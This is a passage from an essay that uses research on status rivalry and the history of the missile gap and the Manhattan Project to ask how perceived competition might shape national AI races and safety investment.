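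Renshon finds that countries with larger status deficits were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes. Deficits within a country's own community seemed to matter most. He also finds that countries that started a conflict gained status over the following five and ten years, as did countries that won one, so using force to improve a country's standing was not necessarily irrational.

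Renshon's *Fighting for Status* describes how states move into and out of peer groups as they rise or fall. A country that overtakes its old rivals may therefore be satisfied only temporarily, because it starts to compare itself with stronger ones. South Korea's goal of joining the United States and China at the top may be an example.

The statistics have two weaknesses. Diplomatic ties show which countries deal with one another, but leaders may measure themselves against different countries. Countries in the same community may also fight more because they are neighbours with disputed borders. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Renshon's book also draws on experiments with political elites and ordinary people, and on histories of cases such as Germany's bid for world power from 1897 to 1911 and Britain's war over the Suez Canal.

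Hafner-Burton and Montgomery's *Power Positions* uses a different network, based on the international organisations that countries joined between 1885 and 1992. Conflict was more common when many states held similar positions in the network, and less common when differences in prestige were large. This fits Festinger's idea that people compare themselves with others of similar ability, and suggests that rivalry is strongest between near-equals.

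These studies measure military conflict, so they help explain how a perceived gap could lead to rivalry but are not direct evidence about safety investment. A government that wants status might race to build the most powerful AI, or it might try to lead in testing it, as Britain did. The choice probably depends on what its peers admire. *The Status of Status in World Politics* reviews books by four scholars, one of whom, Michelle Murray, argues that conflict spirals mainly when other states refuse to recognise a rising power's claims. If she is right, the United States could reduce rivalry in AI by giving China a larger role in writing the rules, though nobody has tested this.

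### The missile gap

American officials once spent years trying to catch up with the Soviet Union in long-range nuclear missiles, even though the Soviets were behind. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts predicted that it would have hundreds of these missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, made some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy promised to close the "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign.

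Photographs from the first spy satellites soon showed that the United States was not behind the Soviet Union in intercontinental missiles. In September 1961 analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for these missiles, and historians now think it had only a handful. The United States had more, as well as a far larger fleet of bombers. The earlier alarm arose partly because people relied on forecasts of missile numbers instead of a count of all nuclear weapons, which would not have made the United States look weak.

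Correcting the mistake did not reverse the build-up. Kennedy expanded the missile programme in 1961, even as the gap disappeared, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans would have made such a large arsenal unnecessary. But the mistaken estimates were only part of the cause, because the Air Force, its contractors and members of Congress had their own reasons to want missiles.

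The build-up probably affected the Soviet Union too. Many historians think Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American lead. If so, the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead helped cause a very dangerous Soviet response, much as Arbel and Tokson fear could happen with AI.

The effect on caution was mixed. Fear of a surprise attack led the Air Force to keep bombers with nuclear weapons in the air for much of the 1960s. Two of these bombers crashed, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and scattered radioactive material. The flights continued long after officials knew there was no missile gap, so belief in the gap cannot fully explain the risk. In 1962, while his administration was adding missiles, Kennedy also ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe to prevent unauthorized use.

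Better information about rivals could still prevent some mistakes in AI. But AI capabilities are harder to assess than the number of missile launchers, because a satellite photo of a data centre doesn't show what the models inside can do.

### The bomb project that outlasted its rival

The American atomic bomb project began largely out of fear that Germany was ahead. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a weapon. Scientists had good reason to worry, because German researchers had discovered nuclear fission the previous year. But the Americans did not know that in 1942 the German army decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb.

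In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around the end of that year, because he had joined it only to deter Germany. Almost everyone else stayed, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May.

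The German threat helps explain why the project started, but the project continued after that threat ended, and by then it had other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan, which had no serious prospect of building a bomb, and some officials were thinking about their future position against the Soviet Union. The project had also employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion, so its leaders would have found it hard to stop with nothing to show for it.

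AI developers could behave the same way. If Chinese companies fell several years behind, American ones would still face pressure from investors, domestic competitors and the cost of their data centres, and officials could find another reason to hurry. The comparison is limited because the bomb was a secret government weapon in a world war, and Japan's continued resistance gave officials a strong reason to finish it. Because there was only one such project, historians also cannot say how much of its urgency came from each rival.

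The project's safety record does not closely follow the German threat either. In 1942, when fear of Germany was strong, the physicists stopped to calculate whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. The chemical company DuPont insisted on building spare capacity into the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington state. Some physicists thought this was needlessly cautious, but in 1944 an unexpected reaction product began to suppress the chain reaction, and the reactor could not have reached full power without the spare capacity.

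In July 1945, with Germany defeated, the Manhattan Project's leaders tested the atomic bomb in New Mexico without warning the people living nearby, partly because President Truman wanted the result in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. In August 1945 and May 1946, two Los Alamos scientists received fatal doses of radiation while handling the same plutonium core in experiments done largely by hand. Japan had already announced its surrender before the first of these accidents, and no other country was close to having a bomb.
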